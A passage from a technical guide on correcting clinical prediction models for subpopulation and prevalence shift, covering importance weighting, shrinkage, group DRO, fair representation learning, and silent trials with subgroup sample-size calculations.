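Sometimes no suitable source of new records exists, or a hospital needs the model before anyone could collect them. The developer in the running example can still change how much each of the 10,000 existing records counts in training, or adjust the finished model's outputs. Each correction undoes one kind of shift and depends on the rest of the distribution staying the same.

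### Importance weighting

Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the records, which here is 0.9 × the error in A + 0.1 × the error in B. The region's average is 0.7 × the error in A + 0.3 × the error in B. Multiplying and dividing each term by the group's share of the training data gives

error in the region = 0.9 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9) × error in A + 0.1 × (0.3 ÷ 0.1) × error in B

The ratios in brackets are the importance weights. Each record from B counts 3 times and each from A counts 0.78 times, so training on the old records minimises the error for the region's mix of patients. In general, a group's weight is its share of the intended patients divided by its share of the training data.

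*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that the harm from a change in the mix of groups depends on how far the proportions move and how much the groups' errors differ. With two groups, the change in average error is the product of these two amounts. In the running example, 20% × 10 percentage points gives the 2-point rise in average error from 11% to 13%.

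Weighting seldom recovers all of that, because it only changes how much each error counts in training. Suppose the weighted model's error falls from 20% to 18% in B and rises from 10% to 10.5% in A. The region's average falls from 13% to 12.75%. But on a random test set with the old mix, the average rises from 11% to 11.25%. A developer who forgets to weight the test results too will conclude that the correction failed.

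Weighting also makes the model less stable, because a few records now have a large influence on it. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

For the running example, the effective sample size is 10,000² ÷ (1,000 × 3² + 9,000 × 0.78²), or about 6,900, so the developer loses nearly a third of the data's precision by correcting the mix. This figure applies to averages over the whole region. Weighting adds no information about group B, for which the developer still has only 1,000 records. This helps explain why Rolf and colleagues found that the mix of records collected matters more than the weights applied later.

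The correction rests on two assumptions. The first is that each group's distribution is the same in the region as in the training data. If B's patients in the region are sicker, or the clinics there use a different scanner, weighting gives B the right share of the data, but B's records still don't represent its patients in the region.

The second assumption is that no kind of patient is absent from the training data. Suppose women over 80 in group B make up 2% of the region's patients but only 5 of the 10,000 records. Each of those records would need a weight of 40, so anything unusual in one of them would strongly affect the model. If there were no such records, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. The developer also needs to know each patient's group and each group's share of the region's patients.

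The same method can correct a covariate shift if the risk for given features is unchanged. The developer weights each record by its odds of coming from the region, estimated with a classifier like the one in the tests for shift. With many features, a few very large weights can again dominate, which sharply reduces the effective sample size.

### Shrinking the weights

Since full weights buy the right mix at the price of stability, a compromise may do better. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, work out the best compromise for two groups, and open with the same proportions as the running example, 10% in training and 30% in the region. Let λ be the share of the total weight that goes to group B. Their bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one is

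excess error ≤ C_bias × (λ − π_new)² + C_var × (λ² ÷ n_B + (1 − λ)² ÷ n_A)

Here π_new is B's share of the intended patients, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of records from each group. The first term is the bias from training for the wrong mix, and it is zero when λ equals π_new. C_bias is large when the two groups need very different models and zero when the same model is best for both. The second term is the variance from learning on limited data. The expression in its brackets equals 1 divided by the effective sample size and is smallest when every record has equal weight.

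Both terms are quadratic in λ, so simple calculus gives the value that minimises their sum:

λ* = (1 − γ) × π_new + γ × π_train, where γ = b ÷ (a + b)

In this formula, a = C_bias, b = C_var × (1 ÷ n_A + 1 ÷ n_B), and π_train is B's share of the training data. γ is the amount of shrinkage, with full importance weights at γ = 0 and no weights at γ = 1.

| Shrinkage γ | B's share of the weight | Weight of a record from B | Weight of a record from A | Effective sample size |
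|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.0 | 0.78 | 6,900 |
| 0.3 | 24% | 2.4 | 0.84 | 8,200 |
| 0.6 | 18% | 1.8 | 0.91 | 9,300 |
| 1 | 10% | 1.0 | 1.00 | 10,000 |

The best γ depends on the amount of data. If it is 0.3 for the 10,000 records, the formula gives 0.04 for 100,000 records, and B's share of the weight would be 29%. For 1,000 records, only 100 of them from B, it gives 0.81 and a share of 14%. If the same model is best for both groups, the formula gives no weighting, which agrees with Kumar and Rose's simulations, where extra weight only added noise.

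Nobody knows C_bias and C_var in practice, so Asiaee and Aryan suggest choosing γ by cross-validation:

1. Split the training records into parts, keeping the proportions of A and B the same in each.
2. For each γ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, train the model with the corresponding weights on all parts but one.
3. Measure its error on the remaining part, counting group A's error as 70% and group B's as 30%. Repeat until every part has served as the test.
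4. Choose the γ with the lowest error and retrain on all the records.

With five parts, each test part would contain 200 patients from B, so neighbouring values of γ will often perform too similarly to tell apart. Repeating the split several times makes the choice of γ less arbitrary.

The gains in the paper's experiments were modest. In a simulation with 2,000 records, where the smaller group made up 10% of records in training and 50% in use, applying about 30% of the weight worked best. The average log loss, a measure of how far predicted risks are from outcomes, was 0.542 with shrinkage, 0.551 without weights and 0.556 with full weights. Full correction was worse than none, but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

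Shrinkage had the clearest advantage over full weighting when the smaller group had almost no records. The researchers trained models to predict income from the census records of 500 people, of whom five (1%) were women, and tested them on a population that was half women. Accuracy was 82.3% with shrinkage, 82.1% with no weights and 81.3% with full weights, which also gave results about four times as variable as shrinkage did. Shrinkage mainly prevented the loss of accuracy and stability that full weighting would have caused, because five women are too few to learn from at any weight.

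The mathematical guarantee covers models such as regularised logistic regression, but not neural networks. For neural networks, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) start from the same trade-off between bias and variance in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*. They optimise the importance weights and the network's last layer together, and report significantly better performance than with the usual weights.

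### When a fairness constraint seems to raise accuracy

Researchers usually judge a fairness method by comparing it with a model trained in the ordinary way. If the training data have the wrong mix, that model is a poor baseline. Asiaee and Aryan argue that researchers can then credit fairness with a benefit that any correction of the mix would have brought.

They demonstrate this with 1,000 census records, 5% of them from women, and a test population that was half women. The ordinary model's accuracy was 74.8%. Adding a penalty for violating demographic parity raised it to 76.2%, so fairness appeared to improve accuracy by 1.4 points. A model with shrunken weights and no fairness constraint reached 77.5%. Compared with that baseline, the fairness penalty lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

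The penalty helped because pushing the model towards equal flagging rates gives the smaller group more influence on training, which partly compensates for its missing records. Choosing the weights directly compensates for them better.

The size of the effect is doubtful. Elsewhere in the same paper, an ordinary model trained on 1,000 records from the same census data reached 82.3% accuracy, even though only 1% of the records came from women. It is hard to see why a milder mismatch should have lowered accuracy by more than seven points. The reasoning does not depend on these figures, though, and anyone reviewing a fairness method can usefully check whether its developers first corrected the mix of patients in the baseline.

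Asiaee and Aryan warn against using their result to dismiss fairness constraints. A constraint that lowers accuracy may still be worth having, and their method only makes the loss visible. The loss can be large. When women made up 10% of the training data, demographic parity lowered accuracy on the census data by 4.6 points.

### Correcting for a change in disease rates

Weighting by group does not help if the disease has become more or less common within a group. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) covers the case where disease rates change by different amounts in different groups, but the sick patients in each group look the same as before, and so do the healthy ones.

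Equalized odds then carries over to the new site, as the conditions for fairness transfer imply. Positive predictive value and demographic parity do not. The share of a group that the model flags is

share flagged = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

If a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, each percentage-point increase in prevalence raises the share of patients it flags by 0.7 percentage points. The better the model separates sick patients from healthy ones, the more its flagging rate changes with prevalence. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model with fixed thresholds cannot satisfy demographic parity under two different sets of disease rates unless the rates in the two groups change in one exact proportion. Demographic parity at one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the model will satisfy it at another.

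The predicted risks also need correcting, and Bayes' rule gives the correction for each group:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the group now ÷ odds of disease in the group before)

Suppose prevalence in group B falls from 10% to 5%. The odds of disease fall from 1:9 to 1:19, so the developer multiplies the predicted odds for every patient in B by 0.47. A patient in B with a predicted risk of 20% now has a predicted risk of 10.6%. If treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 15%, this patient no longer qualifies. The hospital could reach the same treatment decisions by keeping the original scores and raising the threshold for B to 27%.

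Raising that threshold also lowers the model's sensitivity in B, so equalized odds may no longer hold. A hospital has to choose between treating everyone at the same true risk and missing the same share of sick patients in each group. For most treatments, using the same true risk seems better, because the threshold reflects the benefits and harms to the individual patient.

#### Estimating the new disease rate without diagnoses

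The correction requires the new prevalence, which a hospital may not know. Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates it from the model's predictions. It starts with the old prevalence as its estimate, averages the predicted risks of the new patients, takes that average as the new estimate, corrects every patient's risk to match, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the model gives only two scores in B. At the old site, flagged patients have a 47% risk and the others have a 2.4% risk. At the new site, where the true prevalence is 5%, the model flags 13.5% of patients. With the old site's risks, the average risk at the new site is 0.135 × 47% + 0.865 × 2.4% = 8.4%. Correcting the risks to match this estimate and averaging again gives 7.5%. Another round gives 6.8%, and the estimate eventually settles at 5%.

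Black box shift estimation, an alternative to EM, uses the earlier formula based on the share of patients flagged. Asiaee and Aryan recommend EM when the model is well calibrated and black box shift estimation when it may not be. In their experiments, the two methods gave almost the same results with at least 500 unlabelled patients per group.

EM can fail badly when the model is poorly calibrated. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) notes that EM's estimate may then not approach the true prevalence, however many patients there are. Outside medicine, *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) tested models that recognise emotions in text across datasets. On average, EM raised the excess error in the predicted probabilities from 0.112 to 0.122, while a correction based on known prevalences halved it to 0.055. EM did worse because it estimated the prevalences wrongly.

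A small local sample with known diagnoses is safer. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) adds one constant to the log-odds of every prediction, chosen so that the average predicted risk in the sample equals the share of its patients who had the outcome. This requires waiting for outcomes, and estimates from a small sample are imprecise.

#### Resetting the thresholds

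If a law or policy requires demographic parity, the hospital can restore it without diagnoses from the new site. Asiaee and Aryan's procedure works as follows:

1. Estimate each group's new prevalence and correct the predicted risks.
2. Pick a share of patients to flag, such as 15%. In each group, find the threshold that flags exactly that share of the new patients, which only requires counting them.
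3. Calculate the expected error from the new prevalences and from the true and false positive rates that those thresholds had on the old, labelled data.
4. Repeat for other shares, and keep the one with the lowest expected error.

In a simulation that swapped the prevalences of two groups, correcting the risks and resetting the thresholds reduced the demographic parity gap from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0 and lowered accuracy by about 2%. Resetting the thresholds without correcting the risks did almost as well, leaving a gap of 2.3 points. The equalized odds gap grew from 2.9 points to about 15. That is a large increase to accept in medicine for the sake of equal flagging rates, so the corrected risks seem more valuable than the reset thresholds.

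Prevalence also affects how a team should judge a model. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on the early detection of cancer in the gullet, cites research showing that a change in prevalence matters for recalibration, the decision threshold and measuring performance. A team that corrects the risks but reports positive predictive value from a test set with the old disease rate will still mislead readers.

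### Preparing for an unknown mix of patients

Importance weighting requires a target mix, but a company may sell its model to fifty hospitals with fifty different mixes. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) prepares for the worst of them. It chooses the model that minimises

max over all mixes λ of (λ_A × error in A + λ_B × error in B)

The average error across a mix of groups can't exceed the highest group error, so the worst possible mix consists entirely of the group with that error. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that group DRO therefore minimises the error of the worst-served group. The paper groups patients by which tests their doctors ordered. Ordering habits change as medicine changes, so the mix in the training data is a poor guide to the future mix.

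In practice, each training step multiplies every group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current error, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose A and B start with half the weight each, their errors are 0.1 and 0.2, and the step size is 1. B's weight rises to 52.5% after one step and would reach 73% after ten if the errors did not change. As B's error falls towards A's, the weights shift more slowly, and they move back towards A if A's error becomes the larger one.

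Suppose the developer in the running example trains three models with these results:

| Training method | Error in A | Error in B | Average if 10% are in B | Average if 30% are in B | Average if 70% are in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 10% | 20% | 11% | 13% | 17% |
| Weights for the region | 10.5% | 18% | 11.25% | 12.75% | 15.75% |
| Group DRO | 13% | 16% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 15.1% |

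For the region, where 30% of patients are in B, the fixed target gives the lowest average error. Group DRO gives a lower average error than the fixed target only where more than about 56% of patients are in B. Group DRO is the better choice when the mix is unknown or likely to change a lot, or when the hospital has decided to prioritize the worst-served group regardless of the mix.

Like worst-group sampling, group DRO can waste training on a group whose errors come from noise that no model could remove. Small groups are also a problem. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes a lung scan dataset with only five training cases from women with squamous cell carcinoma. With so few cases, a model can memorise them, and nearly all the weight can end up on one difficult group. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the group weights back towards equality, much like shrinkage.

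Group DRO also requires each patient's group label. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses a version that minimizes the worst average error in any sufficiently large subpopulation, so the groups don't have to be listed in advance. But this version may partly optimize for sets of hard cases that have nothing else in common.

In *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) study a different kind of robustness. They measure how much the overall share of patients flagged would vary as one group's share of the population went from 0% to 100%. If the model flags 80% of one group and 40% of the other, the overall share varies by 40 points, which is the demographic parity gap. A model trained to keep this variation small satisfies demographic parity for every mix of the groups, but the guarantee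 covers flagging rates, not accuracy, and fails if the groups themselves change.

Evidence from health records gives little reason to expect worst-case training to help much. In a large study, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared several forms of DRO with variations on standard training (*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*). They concluded that improving subgroup results beyond what standard practice achieves may require more data or less noisy data.

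### Removing demographic information

Another family of methods, fair representation learning, is designed to stop the model from using a patient's group at all. A neural network first turns an image into a list of numbers, its representation, and then makes a prediction from that list. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the same list, and the first network is penalised whenever the second network is right. Ideally, the final list contains information about the disease but not the group.

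#### Why it fails when nothing has shifted

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) proves that this ideal is out of reach when the test data follow the same distribution as the training data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* gives a shorter version of the argument. It calls a method effective if it removes group information that an ordinary model would have used, and harmless if it discards nothing that would help predict the label in the test data. The proof has three steps:

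1. A well-trained ordinary model ignores information that does not help it. If the method is effective, the features that reveal the group must therefore have helped predict the label in the training data, beyond what the signs of disease already showed.
2. If the method is harmless, those features must add nothing in the test data.
3. The same features cannot both help and not help under one distribution, so the training and test distributions must differ.

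The argument assumes unlimited data, and a real model may learn useless group information by accident. But it explains why several large comparisons found no consistent benefit from these methods when the test data came from the same source as the training data, since removing information can help only if that information will mislead the model later.

#### When disease rates differ between groups

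Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, show that removing group information can also create new unfairness. They distinguish two goals. Marginal invariance requires the representation to have the same distribution in every group, which forces the model to flag equal shares of each group. If the disease rates are unequal, some patients must then receive wrong predictions:

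error in A + error in B ≥ difference in prevalence between A and B

If 10% of group A and 30% of group B have the disease, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%, however good the images are. All of that error may fall on one group.

Class-conditional invariance requires the representation to match across groups only among sick patients and, separately, among healthy ones. This produces equalized odds and allows the groups to have different disease rates. Unlike marginal invariance, it also continues to hold if those rates later change. In one experiment, researchers trained models on data with equal rates and then made the rates increasingly unequal. The demographic parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19 under marginal invariance, while the equalized odds gap stayed between 0.03 and 0.05 under class-conditional invariance.

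The damage varied between datasets. On Dutch census data, marginal invariance lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71 and widened the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. On chest X-rays, after the researchers had removed half of the women with fluid in the lungs, the results were milder:

| Chest X-ray model | AUROC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Gap in positive predictive value | Gap in calibration |
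|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Both methods narrowed the gap in error rates here, but an alarm or a predicted risk came to mean different things for women and men. Class-conditional invariance also makes the groups look alike, so if sick patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, it hides a difference that a doctor would want to know about.

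#### The evidence from chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues ran the largest test of such methods at new hospitals, using chest X-ray models. They trained 3,456 networks on images from one Boston hospital, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes and six training methods. The methods included ordinary training, resampling the groups to equal size, group DRO and adversarial removal of group information.

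The corrections worked well at the original hospital. Ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another, and group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with almost no loss of AUROC. In recognising images without abnormalities, however, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

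The team then tested the networks on images from five other collections. Networks with a high AUROC at the original hospital reliably had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less consistently. When the networks diagnosed fluid around the lungs and were compared across age groups, the correlation between the fairness gaps at the original hospital and elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung and groups defined by both sex and race, it was −0.50. This was one of five cases in which networks that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere, which resembles the failed age correction in intensive care.

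Yet the same study contains the best argument for removing group information. The researchers compared ways of choosing a network for a new hospital using only data from the original one. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, choosing the network whose representation encoded the least information about the group led to smaller fairness gaps than choosing the network that was fairest at the original hospital. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of group information gave the smallest average gap.

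This is compatible with the impossibility proof, because the new hospitals' data did differ from the training data. If a network has learned to associate a group with a disease for reasons specific to one hospital, removing the association helps at other hospitals. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* reports a similar pattern from experiments with biased training data and unbiased test data. Removing group information raised accuracy for the disadvantaged group, without lowering the other group's, when the group was easy to recognise from the image. When it was hard to recognise, the methods made predictions substantially worse for both groups.

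Parikh and colleagues suggest that the methods sometimes help also because they remove only part of the group information. In the X-ray experiment above, a separate classifier could identify a patient's sex from the ordinary network's representation with an AUROC of 0.98. After marginal invariance training, the AUROC fell to 0.62, which is still better than chance. They suggest that partial removal discourages shortcuts while leaving the group information that the diagnosis requires. They recommend reducing that information to the lowest level at which predictions remain accurate and fair, and preferring the class-conditional form when labels are available.

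Before correcting for a link between group and disease in the training data, a developer should therefore have a specific reason to think that the link is false or will disappear. For example, a hospital may usually scan one group on an older machine. The higher rate of breast cancer in women needs no correction, because the difference is real and will persist.

### What weighting cannot repair

All the weighting methods assume the labels are correct. In the undertesting example, 60 of the 100 ill patients in group B were never tested and were recorded as healthy. With a weight of 3, these 60 wrong labels count as 180. The recorded prevalence in B stays at 4% instead of the true 10%, because weighting multiplies the patients recorded as ill and those recorded as healthy by the same factor.

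Reweighting can even make predictions worse for everyone. In the same example, a model that could not tell the groups apart predicted a risk of 7.6%. With the region's weights, it would predict 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 4% = 6.8%, which is further from the true risk for both groups. Group DRO does not prevent this either, because it measures error in the worst-served group using the same wrong labels.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, address the labels themselves. Their method treats an untested patient's outcome as unknown and alternates between estimating the probability that the patient was ill and training the model on these estimates. Compared with the alternatives on simulated data, it reduced the performance gap between groups without lowering AUROC, and results were similar on a sepsis task with real records. Any method of this kind must assume that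 tested patients are a reliable guide to untested ones.

Weighting can also be combined with information about which entries are missing, since a missing test result often reflects a doctor's decision not to order the test. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, tried this on 101,766 hospital visits by American patients with diabetes, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their second model added features that recorded missing entries, and weighted patients by race to match a reference population. They capped the weights at the 95th percentile, which limits the influence of rare patients much as shrinkage does.

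| Measure | Ordinary model | With missingness features and weights |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 |
| Brier score (error in predicted risks; lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.213 |
| Demographic parity gap between racial groups | 0.206 | 0.124 |
| Lowest sensitivity of any racial group ÷ highest | 0.444 | 0.291 |

The new model flagged patients at more similar rates across groups, but its sensitivity differed more between them. In the worst-served racial group, it detected returning patients less than a third as often as in the best-served one. This comparison is imprecise because some groups had few returning patients, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap widely. On a second dataset, of synthetic insurance claims, the demographic parity gap grew from 0.693 to 0.730.

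The researchers changed the features and the weights together, so it is unclear which change caused these effects. They describe the outcome as a trade-off and do not consider the model ready for clinical use. Missingness features are also risky at a new hospital, because doctors there may order tests by different rules and a missing result may mean something else.

The table below matches each problem to a correction and to the assumption that a team should examine before using it.

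| What differs | Correction to try | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Group proportions, with a known new mix | Importance weights, shrunk by cross-validation | Each group's own distribution is stable, and no kind of patient is wholly absent from the data |
| Group proportions, with an unknown or changing mix | Group DRO | Each group's own distribution is stable, and the smallest group has enough records to learn from |
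| Features, but not the risk that goes with them | Weights from a classifier that compares the two sites | Patients with the same features have the same risk, and the two sites' patients overlap |
| Disease rates within groups | Correct the risks in each group, then review the thresholds | The disease looks the same as before, the model is well calibrated, and the estimate of the new prevalence is sound |
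| A link between group and disease that exists only in the training data | Partial removal of group information, preferably class-conditional | The link is false or will disappear, and the group is easy to recognise from the inputs |
| Scanners, monitors or other devices | Recalibrate the measurements, or retrain on local data | Paired readings or local labelled records are available |
| Labels that miss more illness in one group | Relabel, test a sample of untested patients, or estimate the missing results | The new labels are accurate, or tested patients are a reliable guide to untested ones |
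| Several of these at once | Local labelled data, with a separate correction for each identified cause | The team has identified the causes correctly, and one correction does not undo another |

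## Checking the model on local patients before release

Even if a developer weights the records correctly and estimates the new disease rate well, the model can still fail in the region's clinics, perhaps because their monitors store readings in a different format. The hospital therefore needs to test the finished model on its own patients before doctors use it.

### The order of the check

1. Freeze the model, including its thresholds and every step that prepares its inputs. Any later change creates a new model, which needs a new test.
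2. Write down the subgroups, the measures and the limits. For the running example, the limits might be a sensitivity of at least 75% and a false positive rate of at most 15% in each group. Clinicians and patients should choose them by weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm.
3. Take consecutive patients who fit the written description of the intended patients, including those with poor images or missing results.
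4. Run the model in a silent trial, which means running it on live patients without showing its output to clinicians.
5. Find out which patients had the disease, using a method that does not depend on the care they happened to receive.
6. Compare each subgroup with the limits, then decide.

If doctors saw the model's output, they would probably test flagged patients more thoroughly and find more disease in them, which would make the model look better than it is. Hiding the output prevents this, but doctors still choose whom to test. The hospital can therefore give a reference test to a random sample of the patients doctors did not test, or ask specialists to review cases without seeing the model's output.

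The problem is smaller for outcomes that a hospital records for everyone. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The model predicted the length of stay for all 1,052 admissions to the heart services in the first half of 2024. Clinicians could not see the predictions, which the team later compared with the actual stays.

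A silent trial also shows how often the model cannot produce a prediction. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends recording missing data, delays and patient types the model does not support. The subgroup results should include these failures. If the model gives no output for 10% of the sick patients in group B and detects 80% of the rest, its sensitivity in group B is 72%.

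*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published silent trials from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the model's outputs against what was clinically true of the patients on site. The review found no formal guidelines for silent trials. An international consortium called CANAIRI is now developing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

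### A silent trial that exposed a file-format fault

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. In a silent trial at a Toronto children's hospital in late 2020, with 523 new kidney observations from 150 patients, its AUROC was 0.50. It flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

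The main cause of the model's poor performance on the new images was their file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the same image-only model, its AUROC rose to 0.84. They had suspected a shift in the patients, who were younger than before (35 weeks on average, compared with 61) and had a different balance of left and right kidneys, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. A hospital that paid to collect more data from younger infants would not have fixed the main problem.

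The researchers then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial with 711 observations from 202 new patients. This was the right order, because the first trial's patients had helped to shape the new model and could no longer test it. The version that included age and side had an AUROC of 0.91, and the results by sex were:

| | Obstructed kidney observations | Sensitivity | Specificity |
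|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 69 | 97% | 53% |
| Girls | 6 | 100% | 59% |

Kwong and colleagues concluded that the model was safe for every subgroup because its sensitivity was above 90% in each. The evidence is much weaker for girls, since only six of them had the condition. The model detected all six, and the study reports a confidence interval of 100% to 100%, but the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%.

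Even six overstates the evidence if some of the observations came from the same girl. The 75 obstructed observations in the second trial came from only 28 patients, and repeated scans of one child tend to succeed or fail together. Reinke and colleagues found in surgical videos that ignoring this kind of grouping can understate uncertainty. The unit of analysis should therefore be the patient, not the image.

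The label is also a weakness, because a kidney counted as obstructed only if the child eventually had surgery. If surgeons operated less readily on some children with the same obstruction, the trial would have recorded those children as healthy, even with the predictions hidden from the surgeons.

### How many patients each subgroup needs

The number of sick patients needed to estimate a sensitivity is approximately

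n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

where 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05², or 246 sick patients. If 5% of patients have the disease, the trial needs 246 ÷ 0.05 = 4,920 patients from the subgroup. If the subgroup makes up 30% of admissions, as group B does in the region, it needs 4,920 ÷ 0.3 = 16,400 consecutive patients. A service that sees 1,000 suitable patients a month would have to run the trial for more than 16 months.

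Other goals need different numbers. The table assumes a prevalence of 5% in both groups and a true sensitivity of 80%.

| Goal | Sick patients in B | All patients in B | Consecutive patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate sensitivity in B to within 10 points | 62 | 1,240 | 4,100 |
| Estimate sensitivity in B to within 5 points | 246 | 4,920 | 16,400 |
| Estimate the gap between A and B to within 5 points | 352 | 7,040 | 23,500 |
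| Have an 80% chance of confirming that sensitivity in B is above 75% | 502 | 10,040 | 33,500 |

The last row matters most for a release decision. With 246 sick patients, the interval extends 5 points either way, so if a model's true sensitivity is 80%, the test has only about an even chance of showing that it exceeds 75%.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommended a smaller sample of at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. With 200, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 80% is still about 5.5 percentage points. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without can give imprecise results, especially for calibration. Riley and colleagues, in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, propose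 calculating the number for each model and setting instead. For fairness, a team has to do this for every subgroup, since a trial large enough for the whole hospital may be far too small for B.

### When that many patients are out of reach

If the reference test is the main limit on the trial, the team can test a larger share of patients in B than in A. Of the 16,400 consecutive patients, 11,480 are in A. Testing all 4,920 patients in B and a random 4,920 in A would save 6,560 tests. To calculate results for the whole region, the team would count each tested patient in A 2.33 times.

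The team could save more tests by using the model's output to choose whom to test. Suppose the model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Among the 4,920 patients in B, it flags about 664, of whom 197 are sick, and misses 49 sick patients among the other 4,256. The team tests every flagged patient but only a random quarter of the rest. It finds about 12 missed cases, counts each as 4, and still estimates a sensitivity of 80%, with 1,728 tests instead of 4,920. But the margin of error widens from 5 points to about 9, because the estimate of missed cases now depends on only those 12 patients. Sampling more heavily among patients just below the threshold, where most missed cases are likely to be, would narrow the margin somewhat.

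If patients are scarce, several clinics can pool their results. Five clinics with 50 sick patients each from B would reach the target. But the pooled figure can hide poor performance at one clinic. If sensitivity is 85% at four clinics and 60% at the fifth, the pooled figure is 80%. With 50 sick patients, each clinic's own estimate has a margin of about 11 points, which is small enough to reveal a failure that large but not a moderate one. The clinics also need to use the same version of the model and the same definition of the disease.

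The remaining choice is to release the model only for groups with adequate evidence and continue the silent trial in the others. This protects patients in B from an unproven tool but denies them any benefit it might offer. If doctors detect 60% of sick patients in B, a model with a sensitivity somewhere between 70% and 90% could be an improvement, and withholding it could widen the gap in care. The hospital should therefore compare the model in each group with current care as well as with the fixed limits.

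### When a gap between subgroups is evidence of a fault

Suppose a model detects severe disease more easily than mild disease. The table compares group A with two possible versions of group B.

| | Share of sick patients with severe disease | Severe cases detected | Mild cases detected | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 67% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Group B, version 1 | 33% | 90% | 60% | 70% |
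| Group B, version 2 | 83% | 85% | 55% | 80% |

In version 1, the model works equally well for similar patients in A and B, and the 10-point gap arises because B has a larger share of mild cases. In version 2, the model is worse for every kind of patient in B, but overall sensitivity doesn't show this because B has a larger share of severe cases. A hospital that looked only at overall sensitivity would investigate the model in version 1 instead of the one in version 2.

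The weighting that Pfohl and colleagues use to compare subgroups can adjust for severity, or for any other control variable V. For a subgroup a, they calculate

T = performance in subgroup a − performance in all patients, weighted so that V has the same distribution as in subgroup a

Each patient's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with the same value of V belongs to the subgroup. In version 2, weighting A's patients to match B's severity gives A a sensitivity of 85%, which reveals the 5-point deficit.

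The right control depends on why the groups differ:

| How the groups differ | Control that should remove the gap |
|---|---|
| The features differ, but the same features carry the same risk | The features, if the model does not use the subgroup as an input or predicts as well as possible |
| Only the prevalence differs, and the disease looks the same | Disease status, if the model does not use the subgroup as an input |
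| The disease looks different, or unrecorded causes make one group's risk higher | The predicted risk, if the model predicts as well as possible for each group |

When nobody knows the cause, predicted risk is the most informative variable to control for. If, among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20% of those in subgroup A and 30% of those in subgroup B turn out to be sick, the model is missing information that subgroup membership would provide. This is evidence of a fault in the model or the labels, because a model that was the best possible for each subgroup would be calibrated in both.

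A model can pass this test and still work poorly for B. For example, a model that gave every patient in B the group's average risk would be calibrated in B but useless for choosing whom to treat. Controlling for features doesn't rule out a poor fit either. The team should therefore also check whether a realistic alternative, such as a more flexible model or a separate model for B, does better for B on the same patients. If it does, at least part of the gap was avoidable.

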